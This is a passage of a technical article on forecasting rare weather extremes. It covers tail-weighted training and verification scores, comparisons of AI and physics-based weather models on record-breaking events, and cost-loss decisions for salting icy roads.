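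Training on the threshold-weighted score with τ at the 90th percentile improved that score on new data by 1.3% on average and 2.5% at best. It worsened the ordinary CRPS by about 3%, because four or so coefficients per distribution parameter cannot fit the middle and the tail equally well. Minimising the CRPS plus 20 times the threshold-weighted score kept nearly all of the improvement and, with a truncated normal distribution, reduced the worsening in CRPS from 3.6% to 1.6%. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025) replaces the sharp cutoff with an adjustable weight, so the forecaster can choose how much ordinary winds count.

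These gains are small and need a lot of data. With 21 months of training data, a fit to a single station gained almost nothing, and the advantage shrank near the 99th percentile even when stations were pooled. The grower with one station can therefore expect little from tail-weighted training.

In a follow-up, the same group tested whether a more flexible model would be enough to calibrate the tail. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) compares EMOS with two kinds of neural network on three-day wind forecasts for the same stations. All three were miscalibrated for winds above 12.5 m/s, roughly the strongest 2.5%. EMOS was well calibrated overall, but its tail was too light, the opposite of the heat-record result.

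Adding the threshold-weighted score to the training of EMOS reduced its tail miscalibration by 45%, with almost no change in the CRPS. This measure combines how often and how far the wind passed the limit. Adding a direct penalty for tail miscalibration reduced it by 65%, but nearly tripled the miscalibration of the whole distribution and worsened the CRPS by 5%. The first method seems better unless the user cares only about extremes. The results for STAC on heat were similar. Removing its tail term raised its occurrence ratio at days 8 to 10 from 1.09 to 1.34, but did not clearly change its Brier score.

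### AI weather models at record values

Post-processing can only use what the underlying model forecasts, and an AI model learns from past weather. Whether it can forecast values more extreme than any it learned from has been in dispute during 2026.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models that give single forecasts (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. They counted as a record any ERA5 value in 2018 or 2020 that went beyond the 1979–2017 range for its grid cell and month, and found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone. Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES overall, but HRES was more accurate on records at nearly every lead time. The AI models also forecast too few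 records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if their forecasts had an "implicit (soft) cap".

Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect model. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, which favours the mean of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained to minimise absolute error, which favours the median. The mean and median are rarely extreme. If the true distribution of a night's minimum temperature is normal with a mean of 2.0 °C and a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, the best single forecast by either measure is 2.0 °C. On such nights when the minimum is −1 °C or below, it averages −1.6 °C, so the forecast is on average 3.6 °C too warm. When the minimum is −2.5 °C or below, the forecast is on average 4.9 °C too warm.

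Zhang and colleagues anticipated some of this and also judged the models on cases in which the forecast, not the observation, passed the record. HRES still did better. But a single forecast from the middle of the possible outcomes is still a poor test of whether a model can represent a record. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used the same method to convert each model's single forecasts into probability distributions before comparing them. GraphCast and FuXi then gave more information than HRES about extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds. The comparison measures potential skill, because the conversion used the same cases as the test.

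AI ensembles avoid the problem, since they forecast a range of outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues compared two of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the heat records of 2022. Three days ahead, Brier scores for records were 24% better for WeatherNext 2 than for the physics-based ensemble, and 21% better for WeatherGen, an operational version of Google's GenCast. Between 39 and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2. EMOS reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to 9 to 16%, but the AI ensembles still had better Brier scores.

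*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's over land in 2022, using thresholds up to two standard deviations beyond the 1979–2021 record. The standard deviation was that of the yearly extremes for the month. For forecasts of extreme cold two days ahead, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted scores were 34 to 41% better than ECMWF's at the record and 20 to 42% better at the furthest threshold. On the 203 cases that passed the furthest threshold, WeatherNext 2 had an average score of 0.38 K, against 0.74 K for the ECMWF ensemble (lower is better), so its improvement included the cold events themselves.

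For heat, the AI advantage grew from 18–34% at the record to 55–62% at the furthest threshold. Most of that growth came from cases in which no record was set. The physics-based ensemble forecast events beyond the furthest threshold 8.3 times as often as they occurred, compared with 0.64 to 2.5 times for the AI ensembles. Only 28 cases passed that threshold, too few to show how well any system forecasts such events when they happen. For wind, one AI ensemble, ArchesWeatherGen, outperformed ECMWF's ensemble at every threshold and lead time. Two others lost their advantage at thresholds far beyond the record at longer lead times, and the smallest, GenCast-mini, was worse than ECMWF's throughout.

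These results are evidence against the claim that AI models generally cannot forecast values beyond local records. They do not prove that the models can forecast weather unlike anything in their training data, because a record at one place may resemble ordinary weather that the model has seen elsewhere. Some of the models had also trained on more recent years than others.

The choice of reference data matters almost as much as the choice of model. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both. When they used the operational analysis as the truth, WeatherNext 2, which starts from that analysis, gave heat records almost exactly the right total probability. In Wang and colleagues' data, with ERA5 as the truth, it gave heat records only about a third of the right total. Some of what EMOS corrected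 in those data was therefore probably a difference between two estimates of the past weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that three of their four AI ensembles, all trained on ERA5, generally lost their advantage at thresholds equal to the heat record when the operational analysis was the reference, but mostly regained it at higher thresholds.

Station thermometers provide a more independent check. At 5,778 stations, with records defined by each station's own history, WeatherNext 2 had a 10% better Brier score for heat records than the ECMWF ensemble at a lead time of three days, and a 19% better score at three and a half days. Still, about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. The forecasts came from the nearest land grid cell, so some of these misses reflect the difference between a cell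 and a thermometer. When a station sets a record, the raw fraction from a good AI ensemble is therefore zero about half the time, so the forecaster still needs a fitted tail.

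## Testing forecast probabilities of rare events

A fitted tail replaces a forecast probability of zero with a small one, such as 0.3%. It is hard to check whether that probability is right because an archive contains few rare events and the usual scores barely change when a small probability is wrong.

### What a wrong zero costs

Suppose the true chance of frost is p and the forecaster issues the probability f. The Brier score is (f − 1)² if frost occurs and f² if it does not, so its expected value is

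p(f − 1)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

If an event has true probability p, a forecast of exactly p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), because the outcome is still uncertain. Any other forecast adds the square of its error. For an event with a 1% chance, a forecast of zero therefore adds only 0.0001 to a score of 0.0099. The table gives the expected scores for several forecasts of this event.

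| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.00998 | 0.070 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 2% | 0.0100 | 0.059 |
| 5% | 0.0115 | 0.081 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by issuing the true probability. They penalise errors differently, however. If an event's true probability is 1%, forecasts of 0% and 2% are equally good under the Brier score, since both are off by one percentage point. Under the logarithmic score, 2% is nearly as good as the true probability, while 0% has an infinite expected penalty.

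The small Brier difference is also hard to detect. A correct 1% forecast needs about 1,600 independent nights, with about 16 frosts, before its expected lead over a constant 0% forecast reaches two standard errors.

### When counting members scores worse than zero

A correct ensemble can even have a worse Brier score than a forecast of zero. Suppose the chance of frost is p every night, and the station and each of the m members freeze independently with that probability. The raw fraction k/m has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/m. The outcome o has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Because the two are independent and have the same mean, the expected squared difference is the sum of their variances:

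expected Brier score of the raw fraction = p(1 − p)(1 + 1/m).

Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, give the same result. A constant forecast of zero has an expected score of p. It beats the raw fraction when

p < p(1 − p)(1 + 1/m), which simplifies to m < (1 − p)/p.

The ensemble forecast and a constant forecast of "no frost" get the same Brier score at 19 members for a 5% event, 99 for a 1% event and 999 for a 0.1% event. With fewer members, always forecasting "no frost" gets the better score.

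If the chance varies from night to night, the count carries information, but it may still not be enough. In the earlier example of 1,000 nights, half had a 1% chance of frost and half a 10% chance. The table compares the expected scores with the score from always forecasting the base rate of 5.5%. Skill is the percentage improvement on that score.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|
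| True chance each night | 0.0500 | 3.9% |
| Raw fraction, 50 members | 0.0509 | 2.0% |
| Base rate every night | 0.0520 | 0% |
| Raw fraction, 10 members | 0.0549 | −5.7% |
| Zero every night | 0.0550 | −5.8% |

Here the ten-member ensemble is perfect but has a skill of −5.7%, and it would need 25 members to beat the base rate. A forecaster who saw only the skill score might wrongly conclude that the model can't distinguish dangerous nights from safe ones.

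The table also shows that Brier scores differ little for a rare event. Scores shrink towards zero as events become rarer, regardless of forecast quality. Ferro (2017), in *Ensemble verification and extreme events*, therefore advises comparing forecasts of different events by skill rather than raw score.

### Which score, and whether to clip zeros

For a rare event such as frost, it makes sense to report both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is always finite and shows how good the forecasts were on average, but it doesn't reliably show when frost followed a forecast probability of zero. The logarithmic score does, but a single such miss makes the average infinite, so a system with one miss gets the same score as a system with fifty.

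Clipping is a common way to keep the logarithmic score finite so that it can still be used to rank systems. It replaces every forecast of 0% with a small floor such as 0.1%. The argument for it is that forecasters who issue 0% rarely mean that frost is impossible, and sometimes the zero is a rounded 0.3%.

The argument against a floor is that it largely determines the score. In the 1,000-night example, frost occurred on 3.5% of the nights when none of the ten ensemble members forecast it. The average logarithmic score on those nights is 0.17 with a floor of 1%, 0.24 with 0.1% and 0.49 with one in a million. The best possible floor is 3.5%, which gives 0.15.

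A floor on forecast probabilities can also be far too high. The most extreme heat threshold that Wang and colleagues tested was exceeded in about 0.005% of cases, so a floor of 0.1% would by itself imply about 20 times as many events as occurred.

Clipping is reasonable when the forecaster does it before issuing the forecast and estimates the floor from past nights, which makes it a simple form of the adjusted count. If the person checking the forecasts clips them afterwards, the score is misleading because it applies to probabilities that nobody issued. That person should instead report how many events followed a forecast of zero. If they have to use a clipped score, they should calculate it with at least two floors.

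### Fair scores

The extra p(1 − p)/m in the raw fraction's Brier score is a penalty for having few members. It can lead a weather service to prefer a worse model. Suppose the members freeze with probability r while the station freezes with probability p. The expected Brier score of the raw fraction is then

(r − p)² + p(1 − p) + r(1 − r)/m.

The score is lowest when r equals (mp − ½)/(m − 1), or zero if that is negative, not when r equals p. With 100 members and a 1% event, the members of the best-scoring ensemble forecast freezing about half as often as it occurs at the station. With 50 members, they never forecast freezing, an example Ferro gave in the 2017 talk.

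The CRPS has a similar fault. Ferro calculates in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* that an eight-member ensemble gets its best ordinary CRPS when it has 79% of the correct spread. Tuning a small ensemble to this score would make it underdispersed.

A fair score is one whose expected value is best when the members come from the same distribution as the weather. The fair Brier score subtracts an estimate of the penalty:

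fair Brier score = (k/m − o)² − k(m − k)/[m²(m − 1)].

If one member of ten freezes and the station does not, the ordinary score is 0.01 and the fair score is 0. The fair score has to be 0 here because, when an event is very rare, nearly every ensemble with any frozen members has just one, and nearly all such nights stay frost-free. If a single frozen member were penalized, a model could improve its score by never producing the event. If no member freezes and the station does, both scores are 1.

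Fair scores are the right choice for comparing models, especially when their ensembles differ in size, because they estimate the score each model would have with infinitely many members. Multiplying the term subtracted in the fair score by (1 − m/M), where m is the number of members tested, gives an estimate for M members instead, so a centre can use a ten-member test to predict the score of a 50-member ensemble. *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (2024) describes this use of small experiments.

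Fair scores are the wrong choice for judging the probabilities that a user received. In the 1,000-night example, the ten-member ensemble has an expected fair score of 0.0500, the same score as the true chances would get. Yet a grower who used the ensemble's counts as probabilities had worse forecasts than the base rate. Ferro therefore recommends ordinary proper scores when people will use the raw fraction as a probability.

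The correction also assumes that the members are random draws. Wang and colleagues applied the fair CRPS to 50 evenly spaced quantiles of an EMOS distribution, which are not random, and they note the mismatch. If the members are correlated, the formula changes, and the correlation can't simply be estimated from the ensemble under test. Readers may also need to check whether a published figure includes the correction. The Python package scores applies the fair correction to ensembles by default, according to its documentation page *Brier Score*.

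### Reliability diagrams with ten events

In a reliability diagram, each point can represent a group of similar forecast probabilities, and a calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. For rare events, nearly all the points fall in the bottom left corner, where 0.1% and 1% look the same. Logarithmic axes and narrow groups at low probabilities make the diagram readable.

A thousand forecasts of 1% are too few to test that probability precisely. If the forecasts are reliable, about ten events should occur. If exactly ten do, the point lies on the diagonal of a reliability diagram, but the 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 5 to 18, assuming that the cases are independent. The result is therefore compatible with true chances from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Narrowing the interval to about 20% either way takes about 100 events, or 10,000 forecasts of 1%.

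The example station has 30 frosts in 600 nights. In the earlier table, frost followed 3 of the 120 forecasts between 1% and 3%, which is compatible with any true chance from about 0.5% to 7%. Pooling all 600 nights gives a more precise check. If the forecast probabilities add up to 30 and 30 frosts occur, the occurrence ratio is 1, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.5. This interval is narrow enough to detect forecast probabilities that are wrong by a factor of three, but not by 20%.

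Real cases are rarely independent, because one cold spell or heatwave produces many of them. Wang and colleagues allowed for this with a block bootstrap, which resamples whole weeks of starting dates with their complete maps. Their most extreme threshold had 654 cases, and the 95% interval for the occurrence ratio of their neural network, STAC, ran from 0.59 to 1.77. About 13 independent events would give a similarly wide interval.

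A correct total can also hide errors in individual groups of forecasts. STAC forecast nearly the right total number of heat records, but when it gave a 6–10% chance of a record (8% on average), one occurred only 6% of the time.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasters only on the extreme events that happened favours whoever exaggerates the risk most. For example, if f is the forecast probability of frost, the Brier score on a night with frost is (1 − f)², so a forecaster judged only on those nights would get the best score by forecasting 100% every night.

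*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with simulated data. Each observation is normally distributed with variance 2/3 and a mean μ that varies from case to case. μ is itself normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1/3, so over all cases the observations follow a standard normal distribution. The simulation compares three forecasters. The perfect forecaster knows μ and issues the correct distribution. The unconditional forecaster always issues the standard normal. The extremist knows μ but always adds 2.5 to it.

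The table gives their average CRPS over 10,000 cases and over only those where the observation exceeded 1.64, roughly the top 5%. The last column is the threshold-weighted CRPS, which uses all cases but counts only thresholds of 1.64 and above.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, extreme cases only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
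| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores better than the perfect forecaster when only the extreme cases are scored. When the observation is 2, the perfect forecast is centred on 0.67 on average, because most of an extreme value comes from unpredictable variation. The extremist's forecast is centred on 3.17 on average, which is slightly closer to 2. If μ explained most of the variation, the perfect forecaster would score better even on the extreme cases. The dilemma therefore matters most for events that are hard to predict, as many rare events are.

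Lerch and colleagues cite the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake as a real example of judging forecasts by a disaster. An Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter in 2012 for not warning the public, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same bias in retail, where a shop reviews its demand forecast only after the strawberries sell out by midday.

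Grouping cases by the forecast, as a reliability diagram does, avoids the problem. For example, a forecaster can safely check how often frost followed forecasts above 5%. Splitting a score by outcome is also safe if the tester reports both parts, as in the earlier comparison of STAC with WeatherNext 2.

### Scores that concentrate on the tail

For frost, the threshold-weighted CRPS equals the ordinary CRPS calculated after replacing every temperature above 0 °C with 0 °C in both the forecast and the observation.

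On the example night, all ten raw members become 0 °C, so the raw ensemble scores 1.5 °C if the station records −1.5 °C and zero if the temperature stays above freezing. The EMOS distribution, which gives a 9.1% chance of frost, scores 1.39 °C if the station records −1.5 °C and 0.003 °C if there is no frost. Its average score is lower, and therefore better, than the raw ensemble's if frosts of that depth occur on more than about 3% of such nights.

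As this example suggests, the penalty for wrongly forecasting zero probability is only the distance by which the temperature passed the threshold. Two models that both give zero probability therefore get identical scores. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* points out that this happens to any forecast built only from past observations when the threshold is the record in those observations. When that record is broken, all such models get the same score, however good their underlying forecasts.

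The threshold-weighted CRPS becomes less able to separate good forecasts from mediocre ones as the threshold rises. In a simulation, the unconditional forecaster's ordinary CRPS was 24% worse than the perfect forecaster's, but its threshold-weighted CRPS was only about 5% worse. Lerch and colleagues tested how often each score detects that a heavier-tailed distribution is the wrong forecast for normally distributed data. At extreme thresholds, the unweighted logarithmic score detected this more often than the weighted scores because it uses every observation.

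Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, prove a more basic limit, that for any weighting of the CRPS one can construct a forecast with the wrong kind of tail whose expected score is as close as one likes to that of the true distribution. The ordinary CRPS also doesn't show whether a forecast exaggerates or understates extremes. In one of their examples, the correct generalised Pareto forecast scores 0.58. By their formula, doubling its scale and shape parameters, which greatly exaggerates extremes, gives 0.79, and so does cutting them to 30% of their values, which greatly understates extremes.

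The ranking of forecasters can also change with the threshold. In simulations, a forecaster could beat a rival by reporting only the results above a well-chosen quantile. Testers should therefore fix the threshold beforehand or show the scores for a range of thresholds.

### Tail calibration

No score can determine whether a forecast's tail is right, so *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking the tail directly. The method assesses how often the event occurs separately from how severe it is when it does.

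The occurrence ratio checks the forecast frequency of threshold crossings. The severity check uses only the cases in which the threshold was crossed, and measures where the observation fell within the part of the forecast beyond it. On the example night, EMOS gives a 9.1% chance of 0 °C or below and a 0.98% chance of −1.5 °C or below. If the station records −1.5 °C, the severity value is 0.98/9.1, or 0.11. Over many frosts, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are close to 0, frosts are more severe than forecast and the tail is too light.

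A forecaster can't pass this check simply by forecasting more frost, as they could with a score calculated only on extreme cases, and the occurrence ratio covers all cases. Both checks are necessary because a forecast that doubles every probability in the tail has the right severity but the wrong frequency, while one that is overconfident on some days and underconfident on others can have the right total frequency and still badly underestimate the severe events.

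Allen and colleagues applied the checks to one-day rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, at thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm (roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles). They compared ECMWF's raw 51-member ensemble, a smoothed version of it, and two versions of EMOS, one using a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution.

The logistic version of EMOS had the better CRPS, by about 1%, but its tail was much too light. Only the extreme-value version appeared calibrated in the tail as well as overall. Even so, the severity test rejected it at 5 and 10 mm but not at 15 mm, where the frequency test gave a borderline result. These tests also treat neighbouring stations as independent, which overstates the evidence for small faults.

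A forecast that gives the station's long-run temperature distribution every night passes both checks, so Allen and colleagues suggest repeating the checks within groups of nights defined by other information. In the earlier example, EMOS gave 9.1% to both clear and cloudy nights. Its forecasts could pass the checks over all nights together but would fail them on clear nights alone.

### How the choice of test changes the winner

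The dispute over whether AI or physics-based models are better at forecasting record-breaking weather depends partly on these choices. *Towards Fair Comparisons* summarises a companion study by Biegert, Allen, Zhang and Lerch (2026) that held the forecasts fixed and changed only the test. The study compared three AI models, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, with ECMWF's HRES on monthly records of heat, cold and wind in 2022. All four models started from the same analysis, which the researchers also used to check the forecasts.

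| Test | Result for HRES |
|---|---|
| Errors on record-breaking cases only | favoured over the AI models |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS on all cases, after converting each forecast to probabilities | best at short lead times, no consistent lead later |
| Threshold-weighted squared error on all cases | worst at longer lead times |

The AI models forecast records less often than HRES did. Most of their error in the tail came from missed records, while most of HRES's came from false alarms. A test on record-breaking cases alone includes the misses but not the false alarms. The researchers attribute the changes in ranking mainly to miscalibration, not to differences in how well the models distinguish record days from other days. Post-processing can correct miscalibration, so the ranking on record-breaking cases alone matters less to a user who post-processes the forecasts.

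The dataset used to define the event also affects the scores. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared two-day forecasts of temperature records using the F1 score, which combines the share of forecast records that occurred with the share of actual records that were forecast. The AI models did better when records were defined from ERA5, and HRES did better when they were defined from ECMWF's own analysis.

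### A checklist

1. Define the event, the threshold and the reference data before looking at any results.
2. Count the independent events, treating one cold spell as one event. With fewer than about ten, report the count and its interval and don't rank systems.
3. List every event that followed a forecast of exactly zero.
4. Compare the total forecast probability with the number of events, and calculate the interval by resampling whole weeks.
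5. Score all cases, with and without the event, against the base rate. Use ordinary scores for probabilities that people received and fair scores for comparing ensembles.
6. Check how well the forecasts rank dangerous cases above safe ones.
7. If the severity of the event matters, check the severity values beyond the threshold.
8. Repeat the checks for different kinds of night and, where possible, with a second set of observations.

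## Acting on a low probability, with road ice as the example

A forecaster may put the chance of ice tonight at 9%, but a road crew can only salt the road or leave it. Whether 9% is enough to act on depends on the cost of salting and the harm an icy road would cause, so two crews with the same forecast can sensibly make opposite choices.

### The cost-loss rule

Since the early twentieth century, meteorologists have used a simple model of the choice of whether to protect against an event. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* uses road ice as an example. Protection costs C whether or not the event happens. Without protection, the event causes a loss L.

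| | Ice forms | No ice |
|---|---|---|
| Salt the road | C | C |
| Leave it | L | 0 |

If the probability of ice is p, salting costs C and leaving the road costs pL on average. Salting is cheaper when C is less than pL, which means

p > C/L.

The crew should therefore salt when the probability exceeds the cost-loss ratio, C/L. This rule minimises the average cost over many nights, but only if the probabilities are calibrated.

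Salt does not always prevent ice. If ice on a salted road still causes a loss R, salting costs C + pR on average, and the crew should salt when p exceeds C/(L − R). Richardson interprets this threshold as the cost of acting divided by the part of the loss that acting can prevent.

Some users also fear one large loss more than many small costs that add up to the same amount. A small council that could not absorb the cost of a major accident should salt at a lower probability than C/L. Richardson suggests finding such a user's threshold by asking them to choose between paying for protection and accepting a stated chance of the worst outcome. The probability at which they have no preference is their threshold, and they don't have to put a price on an accident to find it.

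### The example night

Suppose the example station stands beside a road that ices over when the minimum temperature is 0 °C or below. Salting costs 1 unit and a freeze on an untreated road costs 20, so the crew should salt when the probability of a freeze exceeds 1/20, or 5%.

A crew that relies on the raw fraction, which is zero, doesn't salt the road. A crew that uses the 9.1% from EMOS does, because the expected loss from not salting is 0.091 × 20, or about 1.8, and salting costs 1. Over 100 such nights, about 91 will have no ice, but salting every night will still cost less (100 units) than never salting (about 182).

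Of the other estimates for this night, Laplace's rule (8.3%) and Tukey's formula (5.9%) are above the 5% threshold for salting, while the Jeffreys prior (4.5%) and the base-rate prior (1.4%) are below it. If the true chance is 9.1%, a crew that leaves the road unsalted loses 0.8 units on average, whether its estimate was 4.5% or zero. An error in the probability costs money only if it changes the decision, and even then it costs little if the true probability is close to the threshold.

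The costs need to be estimated as carefully as the probability. Salt and other de-icing chemicals damage soil, vegetation, streams and vehicles. If a crew counted that damage and put the cost of salting at 2 units, its threshold would be 10% and it would not salt the road at a probability of 9.1%.

### Who loses from a false zero

The smallest non-zero raw fraction an ensemble of m members can give is 1/m, so any user whose cost-loss ratio is below 1/m acts whenever at least one member forecasts the event. With ten members, a road crew with a ratio of 5% and one with a ratio of 1% therefore salt on the same nights, although the crew with the 1% ratio should salt far more often.

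The table shows the effect on total cost for three users over the 1,000 nights in the earlier example, half with a 1% chance of frost and half with a 10% chance. Costs are in units of one salting, and the ensembles are perfect apart from their size.

| Cost-loss ratio | Salt every night | Never salt | Raw fraction, 10 members | Raw fraction, 50 members | True chance each night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
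| 25% | 1,000 | 220 | 241 | 220 | 220 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 1,100 | 813 | 661 | 600 |
| 2.5% | 1,000 | 2,200 | 1,252 | 778 | 700 |

The user with a 25% cost-loss ratio loses little by relying on the count from ten members, but the user with a 2.5% ratio would do better to ignore the ten-member forecast and salt every night. Frost follows 3.5% of the forecasts in which no member predicts it, which is above the second user's threshold, so treating a zero count as "no risk" is expensive. A forecaster with an archive could correct this by replacing each count with how often frost followed it in the past. Without that correction, zero counts from an underdispersed ensemble would be even more expensive for this user.

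Forecasters often express such results as relative economic value, the saving from using the forecast divided by the saving from a perfect forecast. Both savings are measured against the cheaper of always and never protecting. A perfect forecast has a value of 1, and one no better than knowing the base rate has a value of 0. For the 5% user, a perfect forecast would cost 55 units, so the ten-member count has a value of (1,000 − 813)/(1,000 − 55), or 0.20, and the true chances have a value of 0.42. For the 2.5% user, the ten-member count has a value of −0.27.

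### Ensemble size and the user

Richardson (2001), in *Measures of skill and value of ensemble prediction systems*, studied theoretically how ensemble size affects users with different cost-loss ratios. He assumed a perfectly reliable ensemble, so that only sampling error reduced its value. For an extreme event that is hard to predict, users with low ratios gain significantly when the ensemble grows from 50 to 100 members, and could gain substantially more from a larger one. The Brier skill score hardly reflects this improvement.

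The Brier skill score gives little weight to the users who most need a large ensemble, those with low cost-loss ratios. Richardson showed that the score equals the overall value of the forecasts to an imaginary population whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only one in twenty of these users has a ratio below 5%.

Real users seem to have mostly low cost–loss ratios. Richardson collected estimates from other studies, including 0.02–0.05 for orchards, 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01–0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads. When he weighted users towards low ratios and considered an event with a 1% base rate, ensembles of several hundred members still offered potential benefits, although the Brier skill score levelled off at 30 to 50 members.

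He also reports that ECMWF's five-day forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, an event with a base rate of about 2%, had a Brier skill score of only 0.06 in winter 2001–02. Yet their relative economic value reached about 0.6 for some users with low cost–loss ratios. That figure is a best case because it assumes each user acts at the probability threshold that turned out to suit them best.

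Studies like this use the raw fraction of members as the probability, which Katz and Ehrendorfer objected to. A user who already has a probability from a fitted distribution would therefore gain less from extra members.

### Salting Interstate 90

The most detailed test of calibrated ice probabilities on a real road comes from Washington State. Interstate 90 crosses the Cascade Mountains at Snoqualmie Pass, where ice and snow closed the road for an average of 120 hours a year between 1992 and 2004. The state's transportation department estimated the resulting loss at $17.5 million a year or more. In *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting for Winter Road Maintenance*, Berrocal, Raftery and colleagues (2010) examined how much money better forecasts could save on a 140 km section with ten weather stations.

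They had no reliable observations of road ice, so they counted ice at a station if, between 1 and 4 a.m., at least 0.01 inches (0.25 mm) of precipitation fell and the air temperature was at or below 0 °C. They counted ice on the section if at least one station had it. This definition misses ice that forms without precipitation, such as when a wet road freezes after the rain has stopped, and it ignores the difference between air and road temperatures.

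Their method did not start from an ensemble. It took a single 12-hour forecast, based on the information available at 4 p.m., and dressed it with the errors of past forecasts:

1. A regression on the forecast temperature, latitude, longitude and elevation gave the centre of a normal distribution for each station's temperature. The size of recent errors gave its width.
2. A logistic regression on the forecast precipitation and elevation gave the probability of precipitation.
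3. Given the forecasts, the data showed no sign that temperature and precipitation depended on each other, so the probability of ice at a station was the product of the two probabilities.

The researchers refitted the regressions every day to the previous 20 days. The method resembles EMOS without the ensemble-variance term, so the width of the distribution did not depend on how uncertain the weather was that night.

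Of the two versions, the marginal model treated the forecast errors at different stations as independent, and the spatial model allowed nearby stations to have similar errors. This choice affects the estimated chance of ice somewhere along the road section. With a 2% chance of ice at each of ten stations, the chance of ice at one or more is 18% if the stations are independent and 2% if they always freeze together. The marginal model overestimated the chance of ice along the section, and the spatial model was more reliable.

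The test covered 275 nights in the winters of 2003–04 and 2004–05. The comparison also included an eight-member ensemble from the University of Washington. Berrocal and colleagues put the cost of treating the road at $100,000 a night. Published estimates of the loss from a closure ranged from $1 million to $18 million a day. With a loss of $1 million, the threshold for treating the road is a 10% probability of ice.

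| Policy | Nights treated | Nights with ice but no treatment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat when the single forecast shows ice | 110 | 35 | $46.0 million |
| Treat when the ensemble's probability exceeds 10% | 161 | 15 | $31.1 million |
| Treat every night | 275 | 0 | $27.5 million |
| Spatial model, probability above 10% | 225 | 1 | $23.5 million |
| Marginal model, probability above 10% | 212 | 2 | $23.2 million |

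Both models cut the cost by about half compared with the single forecast. The spatial model saved nothing further, probably because the weather model already accounted for much of the similarity between neighbouring places. Correcting the bias of the single forecast saved only $0.1 million, so nearly all of the benefit came from having a probability and acting on it when it was low.

The saving of one half is large partly because it is measured against following the single forecast, which was much worse than treating the road every night. Compared with treating every night, the marginal model saved about 15%, or roughly $2 million a year. Ice occurred somewhere on the section on 103 of the 275 nights, so the study tests decisions at a low threshold better than it tests forecasts of rare events.

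The ensemble's misses illustrate the problem of false zeros. One member of eight is 12.5%, which is above the 10% threshold, so if the probabilities came from counting members in the usual way, all 15 untreated ice nights were nights when no member showed ice. The crew would have left the road untreated on 114 such nights, and ice formed on 13% of them. Treating the road on all 114 nights would have cost $11.4 million, less than the $15 million lost to ice.

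Correcting each member's bias left the number of misses at 15. The researchers suggested that combining their method with an ensemble might work better than either alone, but they did not test it.

### How road services use ensembles

A weather model's air temperature is not the temperature of the asphalt, so forecasters usually add a road model, which uses the forecast weather to calculate how the surface warms, cools, gets wet and dries. *Developing Probabilistic Surface Transport Forecasts at the Met Office* (Eyles, Lake and Susorney, 2022) describes a new system that runs the road model once for each of the 18 members of the UK ensemble. Machine learning then corrects the bias of each run, and the probability of ice is the share of runs that have it. The Met Office's operational road forecast was still a single run at that time, and the move to ensembles was still under way in 2024.

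The planned system corrects the ensemble members, then counts those that forecast ice. Counting works well for ice because ice needs both water and a cold surface. *Using Road States for Simplifying Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Jordan, Wiggs and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with ten members, five cold and dry and five warm and wet. Multiplying the 50% chance of a cold surface by the 50% chance of a wet one gives a 25% chance of ice, although no member has any. Counting the members that are both cold and wet gives 0%. According to Jordan and colleagues, the system defines a road as icy when its surface is below 0 °C and has more than 0.05 mm of water on it.

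But the count can also be zero when ice is possible. In Eyles's slides, 5 of 18 members have a cold road and 1 has a wet road, but no member has both, so the chance of ice is given as 0%. Even for a perfect ensemble, a zero count from 18 members is compatible at the 95% level with a chance as high as 15%. The observed water on the road was also often deeper than forecast, which would tend to make the count of icy members too low. A crew with a 5% threshold should not read such a count as a 0% chance of ice.

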